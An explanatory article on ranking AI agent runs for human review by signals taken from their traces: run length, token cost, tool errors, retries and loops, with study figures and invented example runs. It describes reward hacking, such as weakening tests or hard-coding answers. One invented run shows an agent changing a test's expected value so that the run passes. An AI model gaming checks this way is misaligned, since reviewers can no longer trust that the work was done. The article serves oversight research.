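# Using execution traces to decide which AI agent runs to review first

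## What an agent's trace records and how signals are taken from it

An AI agent is a large language model connected to tools and run in a loop. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, finds the tool calls in that text (such as opening a file, running a command or querying a database), executes them and adds the results to the model's next prompt. Zheng and Yang (2027), in *TrajectoryDB*, note that one user request can set off many of these rounds before an answer comes back.

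A run is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the submitted result. The scaffold can save everything that passes through the loop during a run: the agent's messages, its tool calls, the environment's responses, and often token counts and error codes. This log is called a trace, or a "trajectory" in many papers. A step is one turn of the loop, usually one message with one tool call.

A signal is a fact that a program computes from the trace and that may indicate how much scrutiny the run needs. Examples are the number of steps and whether the agent edited a test. The reviewer sees a few signals before reading any output, so that they can first read the runs most likely to be bad.

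Reviewers have a practical reason to want help choosing what to read first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double its merged pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague normally approves) with the help of AI. The company met its goal in ten months, but each reviewer ended up handling about twice as many pull requests, and a growing share of the remaining human review was approval without a comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, so the company's own numbers show no drop in quality, but a drop would be hard to notice under these conditions. Few developers seem to have help choosing what to read. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 13% used AI to prioritise their attention between pull requests.

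Traces can be too long to read in full. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that a long task can produce a trace of more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of it irrelevant to any given failure. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing the full trace helps AI reviewers find problems. Reviewers given only the final code change found 23.03% of a set of known problems, and those also given the full trace found 25.87%. In two of the six set-ups, adding the full trace brought no improvement. Four other arrangements, which varied what the reviewer got from the trace and when to consult it, raised the share by between 4.05 and 7.32 percentage points over the code change alone. This suggests that selecting what reviewers see from a trace matters more than giving them access to all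 of it. The result may not carry over to people, because the reviewers were models and a model had also written the list of known problems.

In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) compute their signals without any model calls and attach them to each trace as metadata. They stress that a signal marks a run as worth reviewing and does not measure the quality or correctness of the result.

### From raw log to labelled steps

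Raw logs come in whatever format the scaffold writes, so they must be parsed first. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, wrote a separate parser for each of three coding agents. Two of the agents produced structured files. For the third, they found tool calls by the tools' names and treated the text just before each call as the reasoning behind it. They then converted each log into the same form, a list of triples in which the entry for step $i$ holds a thought $t_i$, an action $a_i$ and its result $r_i$.

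The length of the trace is $n$, the number of these triples. Its token cost is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\text{tokens}(t_i) + \text{tokens}(a_i) + \text{tokens}(\text{input}_i)\big)$$

where $\text{input}_i$ is the prompt that the model receives at step $i$. The last term usually dominates, because each prompt repeats most of what came before. Suppose a run starts from a prompt of 3,000 tokens and every step adds 1,000 more, 200 of them written by the model. After ten steps the log holds 13,000 tokens of text, but the ten prompts add up to 75,000 and the token cost is 77,000. At twenty steps it is 254,000. Doubling the length has more than tripled the cost, which is one reason to keep the two numbers apart. (The length itself depends on what the scaffold counts as a step: in *DeployBench* (2026) one model averaged 10.4 shell commands per task, or 115.3 once chained commands were split up.)

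Length and cost ignore what happened in the steps. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, label every step with one of 13 symbols, and a symbol depends on the agent's action and the environment's response together. Fixed text-matching rules assign the labels:

| Activity | Symbols and what triggers them |
|---|---|
| Locating code | Lb: views a whole file. Lt: views a chosen range of lines. A third symbol: runs a search such as grep. |
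| Patching | P: an edit with no error in the response. Ps: an edit followed by a syntax error. Pi: an edit followed by an import error. Pr: an edit to a file the agent has edited before. |
| Validating | Vp: a test run with no error. Vf: a test run with a failing test. Ve: a test run with a runtime error. Vr: a script that reproduces the bug. |
| Other | E: installs or builds something. G: anything else, including submitting. |

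Bouzenia and Pradel sorted actions into eight types, partly by hand, without regard to how each action turned out. Including those outcomes makes a large difference. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents on the same scaffold and the same one-line bug in Django, a Python web framework. One took 37 actions and the other 36, so a review queue ordered by step count would place the two runs side by side. The first agent made a single edit with no syntax errors and fixed the bug, while the second made repeated edits, produced 28 syntax errors and failed.

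The rules take little compute and produce the same result every time, but they are crude. An edit that breaks the syntax of a previously edited file matches both Ps and Pr, so a program needs an order of precedence, and the counts depend on that order. More seriously for a reviewer, an edit to a test file gets the same symbol as an edit to the product. Telling them apart requires another rule that checks the file's path.

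### Ten steps, one row

Here is an invented run. The task is to fix a date parser that rejects 29 February.

| Step | Action | Response | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Views all of `dates.py` | File contents | Lb |
| 2 | Writes and runs `reproduce_leap.py` | Exception: invalid date | Vr |
| 3 | Edits `dates.py` | Syntax error | Ps |
| 4 | Edits `dates.py` again | No error | Pr |
| 5 | Runs the tests | One test fails | Vf |
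| 6 | Runs the tests again, with no change | One test fails | Vf |
| 7 | Views lines 40–60 of `test_dates.py` | File contents | Lt |
| 8 | Edits the expected value in `test_dates.py` | No error | P |
| 9 | Runs the tests | All pass | Vp |
| 10 | Submits | Accepted | G |

To turn this into metadata, a program needs a definition for each column. Let a tool error be any call that returns an exception, a syntax error or a failing exit code, which covers steps 2, 3, 5 and 6. Let a retry be a call that repeats the same kind of action on the same target straight after an error: steps 4 and 6. With the token figures used above, the row is:

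| Steps | Tool errors | Retries | Test-file edits | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 77,000 |

The error count includes the error at step 2, even though the agent was trying to reproduce a crash and succeeded. A reviewer should open step 8, where the agent changed the test. The row identifies that step but doesn't show why the agent made the change. The old test may have had the bug written into it, in which case the agent was right to correct it, or the agent may have changed the test because it could not fix the code.

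### Failure, shortcuts and three numbers

Those two readings of step 8 correspond to different things a signal might indicate. A failure is a run whose result is wrong by whatever standard the study uses. A shortcut, which researchers also call reward hacking, is a way of appearing to succeed without doing the task, such as weakening a test. A run can involve both, but many runs fail without a shortcut, and an agent can pass by taking one, for example by hard-coding the answer for the one date that the tests check. So evidence that tool errors are associated with failure is not evidence that they are associated with shortcuts.

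Three numbers measure how useful a signal is, for either target. In an example with ten finished runs, the four that failed had 9, 7, 5 and 1 tool errors, and the six that succeeded had 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 0.

The base rate is the share of all runs that failed, here 4 in 10. Precision is the share of flagged runs that failed. A reviewer who flags every run with five or more errors gets five runs, three of which failed, so the precision is 0.6. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen failed run above a randomly chosen successful one, counting a tie as half. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of a failed and a successful run, and the failed run has more errors in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 0.67. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking would give 1.

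If the agent improves, and the same four failures now sit among sixty successes with the same spread of error counts, the AUROC is still 0.67. But the flag now catches twenty successful runs along with the three failures, so precision drops to 0.13. Papers mostly report AUROC, but precision tells a reviewer what share of the flagged runs are failures.

Failure rates in published sets of agent runs are high. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses three large sets of runs, with failure rates of 83.3%, 52.1% and 58.2%. In the first set, flagging runs at random would give a precision of 0.83. Anyone whose agents fail one time in twenty can expect far more false alarms than these data suggest.

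AUROC can also mislead, because a signal can look strong merely by picking out hard tasks. In an example from the same paper, one agent attempted two Django tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. If every run of the first task is given a risk score of 0.1 and every run of the second 0.9, without looking at any traces, the AUROC over all twenty runs is 0.90. Within either task it is exactly 0.5, because all ten runs have the same score. A within-task comparison avoids this problem by comparing successful and failed runs of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also hold the agent fixed, whereas other studies compare different agents on the same task.

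### Who decides that a run failed

Calculating any of these numbers requires labeling each run a success or failure. For coding agents, the label usually comes from hidden tests. In SWE-bench, the benchmark behind much of this research, each task is a real issue from an open-source Python project whose maintainers have already fixed it. The agent sees the issue and the old code. The run succeeds only if the agent's patch passes every test, including tests that the old code failed and tests that check that nothing else broke.

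Studies differ in how they judge whether a run succeeded. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), a customer-service run succeeds if the final database state and the required messages match a specification. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), human annotators judged 1,302 traces of agents using websites. Bouzenia and Pradel applied a stricter standard to one of their three agents, whose patch had to pass the tests and also be equivalent to the developer's fix on manual inspection.

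Tests take little effort to run and are consistent, but they are sometimes wrong. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that experts had screened for this problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required implementation details that a correct solution need not share. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the task description did not specify. One such task describes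 a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a strong model struggled with them, and it would be a mistake to extend it to all 500. Even so, it comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, and they are tasks that supply a lot of the failures. Mehtiyev and Assunção's 9,374 traces all come from SWE-bench Verified. Some of the runs they count as failed probably contain correct work. (The opposite error exists as well: some wrong patches pass, and leave a clean trace behind them.)

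Comparing runs within a task solves only part of this problem. If a flawed test fails every run of a task, the task drops out because it has no successes to compare. The problem remains for tasks where some runs pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning drew on the project's release notes to recall a parameter that the tests required but the task description did not explicitly ask for. Passing and failing runs of a task like that differ in what the model recalls from training, and counts of errors or retries would not detect that difference.

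## Step counts and token usage

A run's length is the easiest signal to compute, and a long run is plausibly a bad sign. An agent that hasn't found the fault tends to keep searching and editing until it gives up or hits a limit, whereas one that has can edit the code, test it and submit. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) describes how three coding agents, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Prometheus, handled a bug that made pylint, a Python code checker, check files that its settings excluded. OpenHands fixed it with one large edit. SWE-agent identified the problem correctly, but its first edit made pylint skip every file, and it then spent its time debugging and writing new tests. Prometheus also identified the cause, but it kept reading code to learn how the settings worked until it hit a limit, and it never produced a patch.

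Step counts should separate failed runs from successful ones if most failures look like that, but the result depends on which runs a study compares.

### The same agent on different tasks

Studies usually compare an agent's failed runs with its successful ones. Majgaonkar and colleagues did this for their three agents on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, two subsets of the same benchmark. Failed runs were longer on average in all six cases, by 12.6% (SWE-agent on Lite) to 82.5% (OpenHands on Verified).

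The step counts of failed and successful runs overlap a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent's failed runs averaged 180 steps and its successful runs 152, but the standard deviation within each group was nearly 60, about twice the gap between the averages. Its longest run was a success, at 447 steps, compared with 377 for the longest failure. The longest run on Lite was also a success.

Mehtiyev and Assunção repeated the comparison for 19 agents, each a pairing of a scaffold with one or more models. For every one of them, failed runs were longer, by between 14.0% and 111.9%. They also report Cliff's delta, a measure of how often the failed run is the longer one in a random pair. If $L_F$ is the length of a randomly chosen failed run and $L_S$ that of a randomly chosen successful run, then

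$$\delta = P(L_F > L_S) - P(L_F < L_S), \qquad \text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + \delta}{2}$$

Across the 19 agents, $\delta$ ranges from 0.173 to 0.567, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.78, with a median of 0.69. Length therefore carries some information about whether an agent's run failed, but far from enough to separate failed runs from successful ones.

The percentage by which failed runs are longer than successful ones is a poor guide to how well length separates the two. Trae with the Doubao model had failed runs 65.1% longer than its successful ones and an AUROC of 0.66, while SWE-agent with Claude 3 Opus had a gap of only 20.4% but an AUROC of 0.75. A few very long failures can raise the average a lot without making it easier to tell the failed run from the successful one by length in most pairs.

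The relation also appears outside bug fixing. In the 51 tasks of *DeployBench*, an agent has to install the software behind a published research paper on a bare machine and get it running. Each of the five models tested used on average 28% to 97% more tokens in its failed runs than in its successful ones, although the two weakest models solved only four and six tasks, so their averages for successful runs are based on very little data. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) cites a larger gap from an earlier study, *SWE-Effi*, in which failed attempts used about four times the resources of successful ones. Since token use grows faster than the number of steps, gaps in tokens should be larger than gaps in steps.

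All these figures mix hard tasks with easy ones. The failures come mostly from hard tasks, which take longer whether or not the agent solves them. Mehtiyev and Assunção used the share of agents that solved a task as a measure of its difficulty. All 19 agents took more steps on the tasks that fewer agents solved, with rank correlations between −0.13 and −0.57. (A task with an unfair test also counts as hard on this measure, since few agents pass it.)

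Differences in task difficulty alone can produce a gap in step counts between failed and successful runs as large as any that Majgaonkar and colleagues found. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps on every easy task and 60 on every hard one, whether or not it succeeds. It attempts 100 of each and solves 90 easy tasks and 30 hard ones. Its failed runs then average 55 steps, 83% more than the average of 30 for its successful runs. But the step counts would not help a reviewer who already knows which tasks are hard to tell which runs failed.

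In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026), issue difficulty predicted failure better than traces of runs in progress did. A reference score based only on how hard each issue is for other models reached an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors that read those traces reached about 0.62.

The link between difficulty and run length is stronger for some models than others. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on SWE-bench Verified using the same scaffold. The models all solved the same 230 problems and all failed another 100. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million more tokens on the problems every model failed than on those every model solved. For Kimi-K2, the difference was about two million. A long run is therefore a more visible sign of trouble in Kimi-K2 than in GPT-5, and a team can't use one model's threshold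 for the other.

### Different agents on the same task

Comparing runs of the same task controls for task difficulty. Of the 500 tasks in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, 416 had at least one agent that succeeded and one that failed. For each of these tasks, they compared the average length of the successful runs with that of the failed runs. The relation between length and failure reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6. The successful runs were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks, or 63%.

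Successful runs can be longer than failed runs on the same task even if working longer doesn't help. On any one task, the successes come mostly from strong agents and the failures mostly from weak ones, so any habit of the strong agents will look like a sign of success. Suppose ten strong agents take 50 steps each and eight of them solve a task, while ten weak agents take 30 steps each and three of them solve it. The successful runs average 44.5 steps and the failed runs 34.4, even though length and outcome are unrelated within each group. In the real data, the stronger agents read more code before editing and spent a larger share of their steps on testing, and both habits probably lengthen a run.

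The reversal could disappear with other agents. In Bai and colleagues' data, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 combined high accuracy with low token use, while Kimi-K2 had the highest token use and the lowest accuracy of the eight models. If only those three attempted a task, the failed runs would tend to be the ones that used more tokens.

The 63% figure is also uncertain. The 19 agents ran in eight different scaffolds, which don't all count steps the same way. And the significance test (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹) treats the 416 tasks as independent, although the same 19 agents attempted nearly all of them, so a few agents with unusual habits could shift the results for many tasks in the same direction.

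*DeployBench* shows what happens when a queue mixes agents of different strength. All five models used the OpenHands scaffold, and the figures are averages per task:

| Model | Tasks solved (of 51) | Steps | Shell commands | Sub-commands | Tokens, solved runs | Tokens, failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | 44.5 | 37.2 | 178.7 | 1.63M | 2.69M |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 58.7 | 53.3 | 143.0 | 1.84M | 2.36M |
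| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 14 | 57.8 | 55.3 | 84.5 | 1.49M | 2.94M |
| Grok-4.20 | 6 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 115.3 | 0.42M | 0.80M |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 4 | 21.7 | 19.9 | 75.3 | 0.45M | 0.66M |

For each model, failed runs used at least 28% more tokens than solved ones. Across all 255 runs, the gap is only about 12%, because Grok-4.20 and GPT-5.4-Mini, whose runs are short, account for half of the failures. Flagging every run above 1.5 million tokens would include the average successful run by GPT-5.3-Codex but miss the average failed run by GPT-5.4-Mini.

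### The same agent on the same task

Testing whether length is informative about the run itself, rather than the agent or task, requires running the same agent on the same task more than once. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task, while Bai and colleagues had four. For each model and problem, Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs by token cost, from lowest to highest, and compared accuracy at each rank.

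Accuracy rose modestly from the run with the lowest token usage to the next lowest, then levelled off. The paper describes a plateau in its main results, but its introduction and separate analysis of output tokens report that accuracy fell at the highest usage. Either way, the relation is not linear, and a single threshold on length would fit it badly.

The averages may understate any relation. On many of the 500 problems, a model solved either all four runs or none, so accuracy was the same at every rank. Some variation remains to explain, because Shi and Assunção found in a pilot with repeated runs that the same model often solves an issue in some runs and fails it in others. But reading traces did not measurably improve their predictors once difficulty and model ability were known. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also isolate comparisons within one model and task, by splitting AUROC into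 two parts.

Bai and colleagues also looked at where the extra tokens go. In the more expensive runs, the agent viewed and edited the same files again much more often. They interpret this as redundant work that explains why expensive runs fail. That is a reasonable guess, since loops are one cause of long runs, but the comparison doesn't establish it. They sorted the runs by cost, not by outcome, and a longer run has more opportunities to reopen a file.

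Some evidence suggests that an agent can return to files more often without failing more often. Trivedi and Schmitt built six pairs of code repositories, each with a clean version and a messy version that behave the same. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks, ten times on each version. On the cleaner code, the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. On tasks that crossed several modules, it returned about half as often. The pass rates were nearly the same, at 91.3% on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. A reviewer should therefore expect longer runs with more backtracking in a messy codebase, and shouldn't take either as a sign that the agent did worse than usual.

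#### How much do repeated runs vary?

Bai and colleagues give two figures that look hard to reconcile. In the abstract, runs on the same task differ by up to 30 times in total tokens. In their chart of repeated runs, the most expensive of the four costs about twice as much as the cheapest. The larger figure is an extreme and the smaller one an average over 500 problems, so both can be true. If 499 problems had a ratio of 2 and one had a ratio of 30, the average would be 2.06. (The claim about 30 times also doesn't specify that the two runs came from the same model.)

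Trivedi and Schmitt found something similar with ten repeats. The run with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the run with the fewest. The ratio is slightly higher, as expected, because ten runs usually vary over a wider range than four. Their most extreme task ranged from 1.4 million to 10.6 million input tokens, with the same agent, prompt and code. For a reviewer, the typical ratios matter more than the extremes, because they show that one run of a task can easily use twice as many tokens as another without anything unusual having happened.

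### What a step contains

Step counts are comparable only if each step holds about the same amount of work. In *DeployBench*, Grok-4.20 chained about eleven sub-commands together in each command, while Gemini-3.1-Pro used fewer than two. Gemini's runs had nearly four times as many steps as Grok's but fewer sub-commands. Since both models used the same scaffold, tools and prompt, the difference comes from how each model writes its commands. Switching models can therefore change how much work a step represents, even if a team changes nothing else.

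Waiting for commands to finish can also add steps. OpenHands lets the model set a time limit for each shell command. GPT-5.3-Codex set one on every call, and Gemini-3.1-Pro set one on 2% of its calls. When a command ran long, the shell tool often stopped waiting before the command finished, and Gemini's trace grew without any further installation work. *DeployBench* attributes part of the difference in trace length between the models to how they set time limits.

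The units differ even more between scaffolds and between studies. Majgaonkar and colleagues count a thought, an action and its result as separate steps, so 152 of their steps may be only about 50 turns of the agent's loop. By their count, SWE-agent's runs were two to three times as long as those of OpenHands, but the two agents used different versions of Claude. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the same two scaffolds using the same model, Claude 4 Sonnet, the medians were 56 and 60 steps. Much of the difference in the first study may therefore come from the models rather than the scaffolds.

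Token counts avoid the problem of chained commands, but they depend on how the scaffold handles old messages. In Bai and colleagues' set-up, every prompt carried the full conversation so far, unchanged. A scaffold that shortens or summarises old messages would use fewer tokens for the same work. Two runs with equal token totals can also have quite different dollar costs, because providers charge far less for input that the model has recently processed than for new input or for output. A team can use any of these measures as long as it sticks to one and doesn't compare the numbers across scaffolds.

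### Unusually short runs

The picture of a stuck agent that keeps trying leaves out the agents that stop too early. In *DeployBench*, 102 of the 181 failures were runs that the agent itself ended, before it ran out of time or steps. GPT-5.4-Mini ended 42 of its 47 failed runs this way. Its failures took 5.8 minutes on average and its successes 10.2, so for this model the quick runs were the suspicious ones. (It still used more tokens when it failed. Time and tokens can point in opposite directions, probably because long builds and downloads take minutes but add little text.)

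In one *DeployBench* task, the agent had to build SILT, a 2011 storage system, on a modern machine, where several of the programming interfaces SILT relied on had changed or disappeared. GPT-5.4-Mini fixed the include paths and made some simple substitutions, then stopped early and reported partial success. GPT-5.3-Codex solved the task by writing a 52-line compatibility file and changing eight other files. A reviewer who didn't know how long the task should take could easily mistake the shorter run for the more efficient one.

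Failed runs on coding benchmarks can also be short. Prometheus's shortest failed run on SWE-bench Verified had 11 steps, while its shortest success had 28. Majgaonkar and colleagues infer that there are two kinds of failure, one that ends fairly quickly and another that drags on unpredictably. In Bai and colleagues' repeated runs, the cheapest of the four was a little less accurate than the next cheapest. The effect is modest, but a rule that flags only long runs would miss the failures among short ones.

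Most short runs are presumably short because the task was easy, so shortness alone is a weak reason to suspect a run. It is a stronger reason when comparable runs by the same agent were much longer.

It is useful to record how a run ended separately from its length. Runs that reach their step or time limit are necessarily long, and they often fail because the agent never finished, so they create a correlation between length and failure. Majgaonkar and colleagues attribute many of Prometheus's failures to such limits. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands's longest success took 295 steps and its longest failure took 297. On Lite, the figures were 297 and 296. These figures suggest a cap of about 100 turns. If a trace shows that the agent ran out of turns, the reviewer doesn't need a step count to know that something is wrong. Once those runs are flagged separately, length may be a weaker predictor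 of failure among the rest.

### Judging a long run

A team that has kept traces of an agent's past runs on one kind of task, such as small bug fixes in one codebase, can replace a new run's raw step or token count with a percentile, for example "longer than 95% of comparable runs". A percentile is safer than a ratio because repeated runs of one task often differ by a factor of two, so a rule that flags any run at twice the usual length would catch many ordinary runs. The team can use the same traces to identify unusually short runs.

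A run that stands out on this measure probably either met a task that was harder than its category suggests or repeated its own work. A harder task makes failure more likely, but repeated work may not, judging by how little accuracy changed among those of Bai and colleagues' repeated runs that used more tokens. The count alone doesn't show which explanation applies, so the reviewer has to look at what the agent did in the extra steps. This is an inference from the studies' results, since none of them tested a baseline of this kind on everyday work and most of their evidence comes from Python bug fixes with hidden tests.

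A team often knows an agent's usual run length only across all its work, not for each kind of task. Length is still somewhat useful then. If an agent's long runs come from hard tasks, they are a sensible place to look for failures, and a reviewer doesn't need to control for difficulty as a researcher testing whether long runs are worse would. The relevant figure for a mixed queue is the AUROC of about 0.69 for a typical agent in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, which is a small advantage when failures are rare. For an agent that fails one time in twenty, about one in eight of the longest tenth of its runs would be failures, assuming that the lengths of failed and successful runs (on a logarithmic scale) follow bell curves of equal width.

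Reviewers can conclude almost nothing from a run being long if the agent or scaffold is new, or if the queue mixes several agents. A hundred steps may be normal for one agent and three times the norm for another.

Expert time estimates and the size of the fix are both poor guides to how long a task should take an agent. SWE-bench Verified includes expert judgements of how much time a developer would need for each task, and Bai and colleagues found only a modest rank correlation between those judgements and the tokens that agents used (Kendall's tau of 0.32). About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, even though each needs changes to at most ten lines in a single file and human annotators expected it to take less than an hour.

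Agents also can't reliably predict how many tokens they will use. Bai and colleagues had each model inspect the repository and estimate its own token use before starting. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and all eight models tended to guess too low. Flagging every run that exceeded its own estimate would therefore flag most of the queue.

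## Tool errors, retries and loops

Some of the extra steps in a long run come from problems visible in the trace, such as failed commands, repeated attempts at them, or a test that keeps failing after every edit. A program can count these events, and a reviewer can go straight to the steps where they happened. The counts may also help identify failed runs, but that depends heavily on which events the program counts.

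### Detecting tool errors

The best evidence of a tool error is a field that marks the call as failed. Every shell command returns an exit code, which by convention is zero for success and any other number for failure. Anthropic's tool interface marks failures with an `is_error` flag, and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, uses `isError`.

Even these fields need interpreting. The search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, even though the search worked. A command such as `pytest | tail` normally returns 0 even when tests fail, because the shell reports only the last program's exit code. OpenHands records −1 when its shell tool stops waiting for a command that is still running. *DeployBench* counts those cases as failed commands, and Gemini-3.1-Pro had 1,299 of them in 2,820 shell commands.

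If a trace has no such fields, the program has to search the text for words like "error", "failed" or "exception", which will flag some steps that succeeded and miss some that failed. For example, the search flags an agent opening a file called `error_handlers.py` and a build that ends with "0 errors", but misses a failed command that returns `sudo: not found`. *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, computes its error rate from keywords and describes the result as a lower bound because keywords miss semantic errors, but this is only right if false matches are rare.

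*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reduces false matches by checking the most reliable evidence first. Its detector reads explicit flags, then applies agent-specific rules, then looks for standard error prefixes. A prefix produces fewer false matches than a keyword because the contents of a file rarely begin with "Error:".

Empty results are harder to classify, because many commands print nothing when they succeed. Chen and colleagues treat them as failures, along with actions that change nothing. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent tried to find a code repository and move into it with one command. The command printed nothing, and the agent stayed where it was. It then built a website in the wrong directory, and the first error appeared only at step 23, when `git` reported no repository. The exit code would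 probably not have helped, because when the search finds nothing, the command becomes "move to the current directory", which succeeds. It makes sense to count empty results only for tools that should return something, such as a search or a database query, and to keep them in a separate column from errors.

### Faults of the environment and faults of the agent

An error can come from an outage that the agent had no part in. Chen and colleagues use a simple rule: if a quota, an outage or a full context window mainly explains the event, it belongs to the environment, and otherwise to the agent's execution. Woo and colleagues sort errors by what the agent should do next:

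| Kind of error | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A service is briefly unavailable (HTTP 503) | Repeat the call, if repeating it is safe |
| Fixable | An edit fails because a required value is empty | Call again with the value corrected |
| Unrecoverable | Access requires a token the agent lacks (HTTP 403) | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A missing file, or a non-zero exit code | Depends on the context |

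A plain retry count doesn't distinguish sensible retries, such as those after a 503, from pointless ones, such as those after a 403. A low count can also mean the agent didn't retry when it should have. When Woo and colleagues left a transient error in the tool's response without further guidance, five of six mid-sized open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Some retries also come from the scaffold. For example, Google's Agent Development Kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times.

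Environment faults seem to explain a small share of failures. Zhao and colleagues studied 1,794 runs by seven models in three scaffolds on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, they looked for the error that, in hindsight, determined the outcome. An external blocker was the cause in 8.8% of the failed runs, and in 57.9% the agent had ignored, forgotten or misread information available to it. But the study excluded 1,197 of 5,040 planned runs because they ended abnormally, mostly due to infrastructure problems. A team's own queue will contain such runs, so its share of environment faults may be much higher.

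Runs ruined by an outage shouldn't simply move down the review queue, because their results are still unusable. They need a rerun more than a careful reading, and a separate label lets a team handle them that way. Sometimes the agent will have caused the labeled failure itself, by sending requests too quickly and hitting rate limits, or by repeatedly printing large files and filling its context window.

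### Detecting loops

Chen and colleagues look for three patterns: repeated calls with identical inputs, repeated calls whose inputs vary systematically, and repeated cycles through several tools. They don't give exact thresholds. The rules below are one way to define these patterns, with an arbitrary minimum of three repetitions.

```
Each step has a tool, a target, an input and a result.
Before comparing results, remove times and process numbers.

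IDENTICAL CALLS
  for any 3 steps in a row:
    if the tool, input and result are the same in all 3:
      flag them

DRIFTING INPUT
  for any 3 steps in a row:
    if the tool is the same in all 3
    and every result is empty or an error
    and each input differs from the one before
        but is at least 70% similar to it:
      flag them

REPEATED CYCLE
  for each length p from 2 to 5:
    for any 3p steps in a row:
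      split them into 3 blocks of p steps
      if the blocks have the same tools and targets in the same order
      and each block uses at least 2 different tools
      and all 3 blocks end in the same error:
        flag them
```

Here is an invented run in which an agent has to repair a currency converter.

| Step | Call | Result | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request exchange rates | Error: rate limit | |
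| 2 | Request exchange rates | Data | |
| 3 | Search for `parse_rate` | No matches | Drifting input |
| 4 | Search for `parse_rates` | No matches | Drifting input |
| 5 | Search for `parse_fx_rate` | No matches | Drifting input |
| 6 | View `convert.py` | File contents | |
| 7 | Edit `convert.py` | Saved | Cycle |
| 8 | Run the tests | `test_yen` fails | Cycle |
| 9 | Edit `convert.py` | Saved | Cycle |
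| 10 | Run the tests | `test_yen` fails | Cycle |
| 11 | Edit `convert.py` | Saved | Cycle |
| 12 | Run the tests | `test_yen` fails | Cycle, identical calls |
| 13 | Run the tests | `test_yen` fails | Identical calls |
| 14 | Run the tests | `test_yen` fails | Identical calls |
| 15 | Submit | Accepted | |

The retry at step 2 correctly gets no flag. Step 12 belongs to two patterns, so a program that adds up the lengths of all loops would count it twice.

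The cycle rule's conditions on results matter most, because ordinary debugging also alternates between editing and testing. Without the requirement that every block end in the same error, the rule would flag an agent that went from five failing tests to three and then to one. The requirement also makes the rule miss an agent that makes no progress but produces a new error each time.

How much the first rule finds depends on the agent and its tools. In *DeployBench*, excluding timeouts, the agent's next command was an exact copy of the failed one in at most 37 of 2,809 cases. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), where agents use scientific tools, identical repetition was common, and agents scored only 35.7% on a measure of how often they avoided it. A program that checks only for identical calls could work well on runs like those in *SciAgentGym* but find almost nothing in runs like those in *DeployBench*.

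Studies also define loops so differently that their loop counts are not comparable. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated from the third time the agent takes the same action in the same state, even if other steps come in between. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) counts any sequence of three or more actions that occurs at least twice in an attempt. If overlapping sequences count, the converter run has a loop by the second definition once the agent has edited, tested, edited, tested and edited again, whatever the tests returned.

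### Do failed runs contain more errors?

The largest analysis of this question is a personal blog post. Shailja Thakur (2026), in *What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal*, downloaded about 48,580 runs by 134 agent systems from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified and computed more than 40 features from them. To compare successful and failed runs, the post uses Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups:

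$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{success}} - \bar{x}_{\text{failure}}}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the pooled standard deviation. For the number of errors in a run, $d$ was −0.14, so the two groups' averages were about a seventh of a standard deviation apart. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

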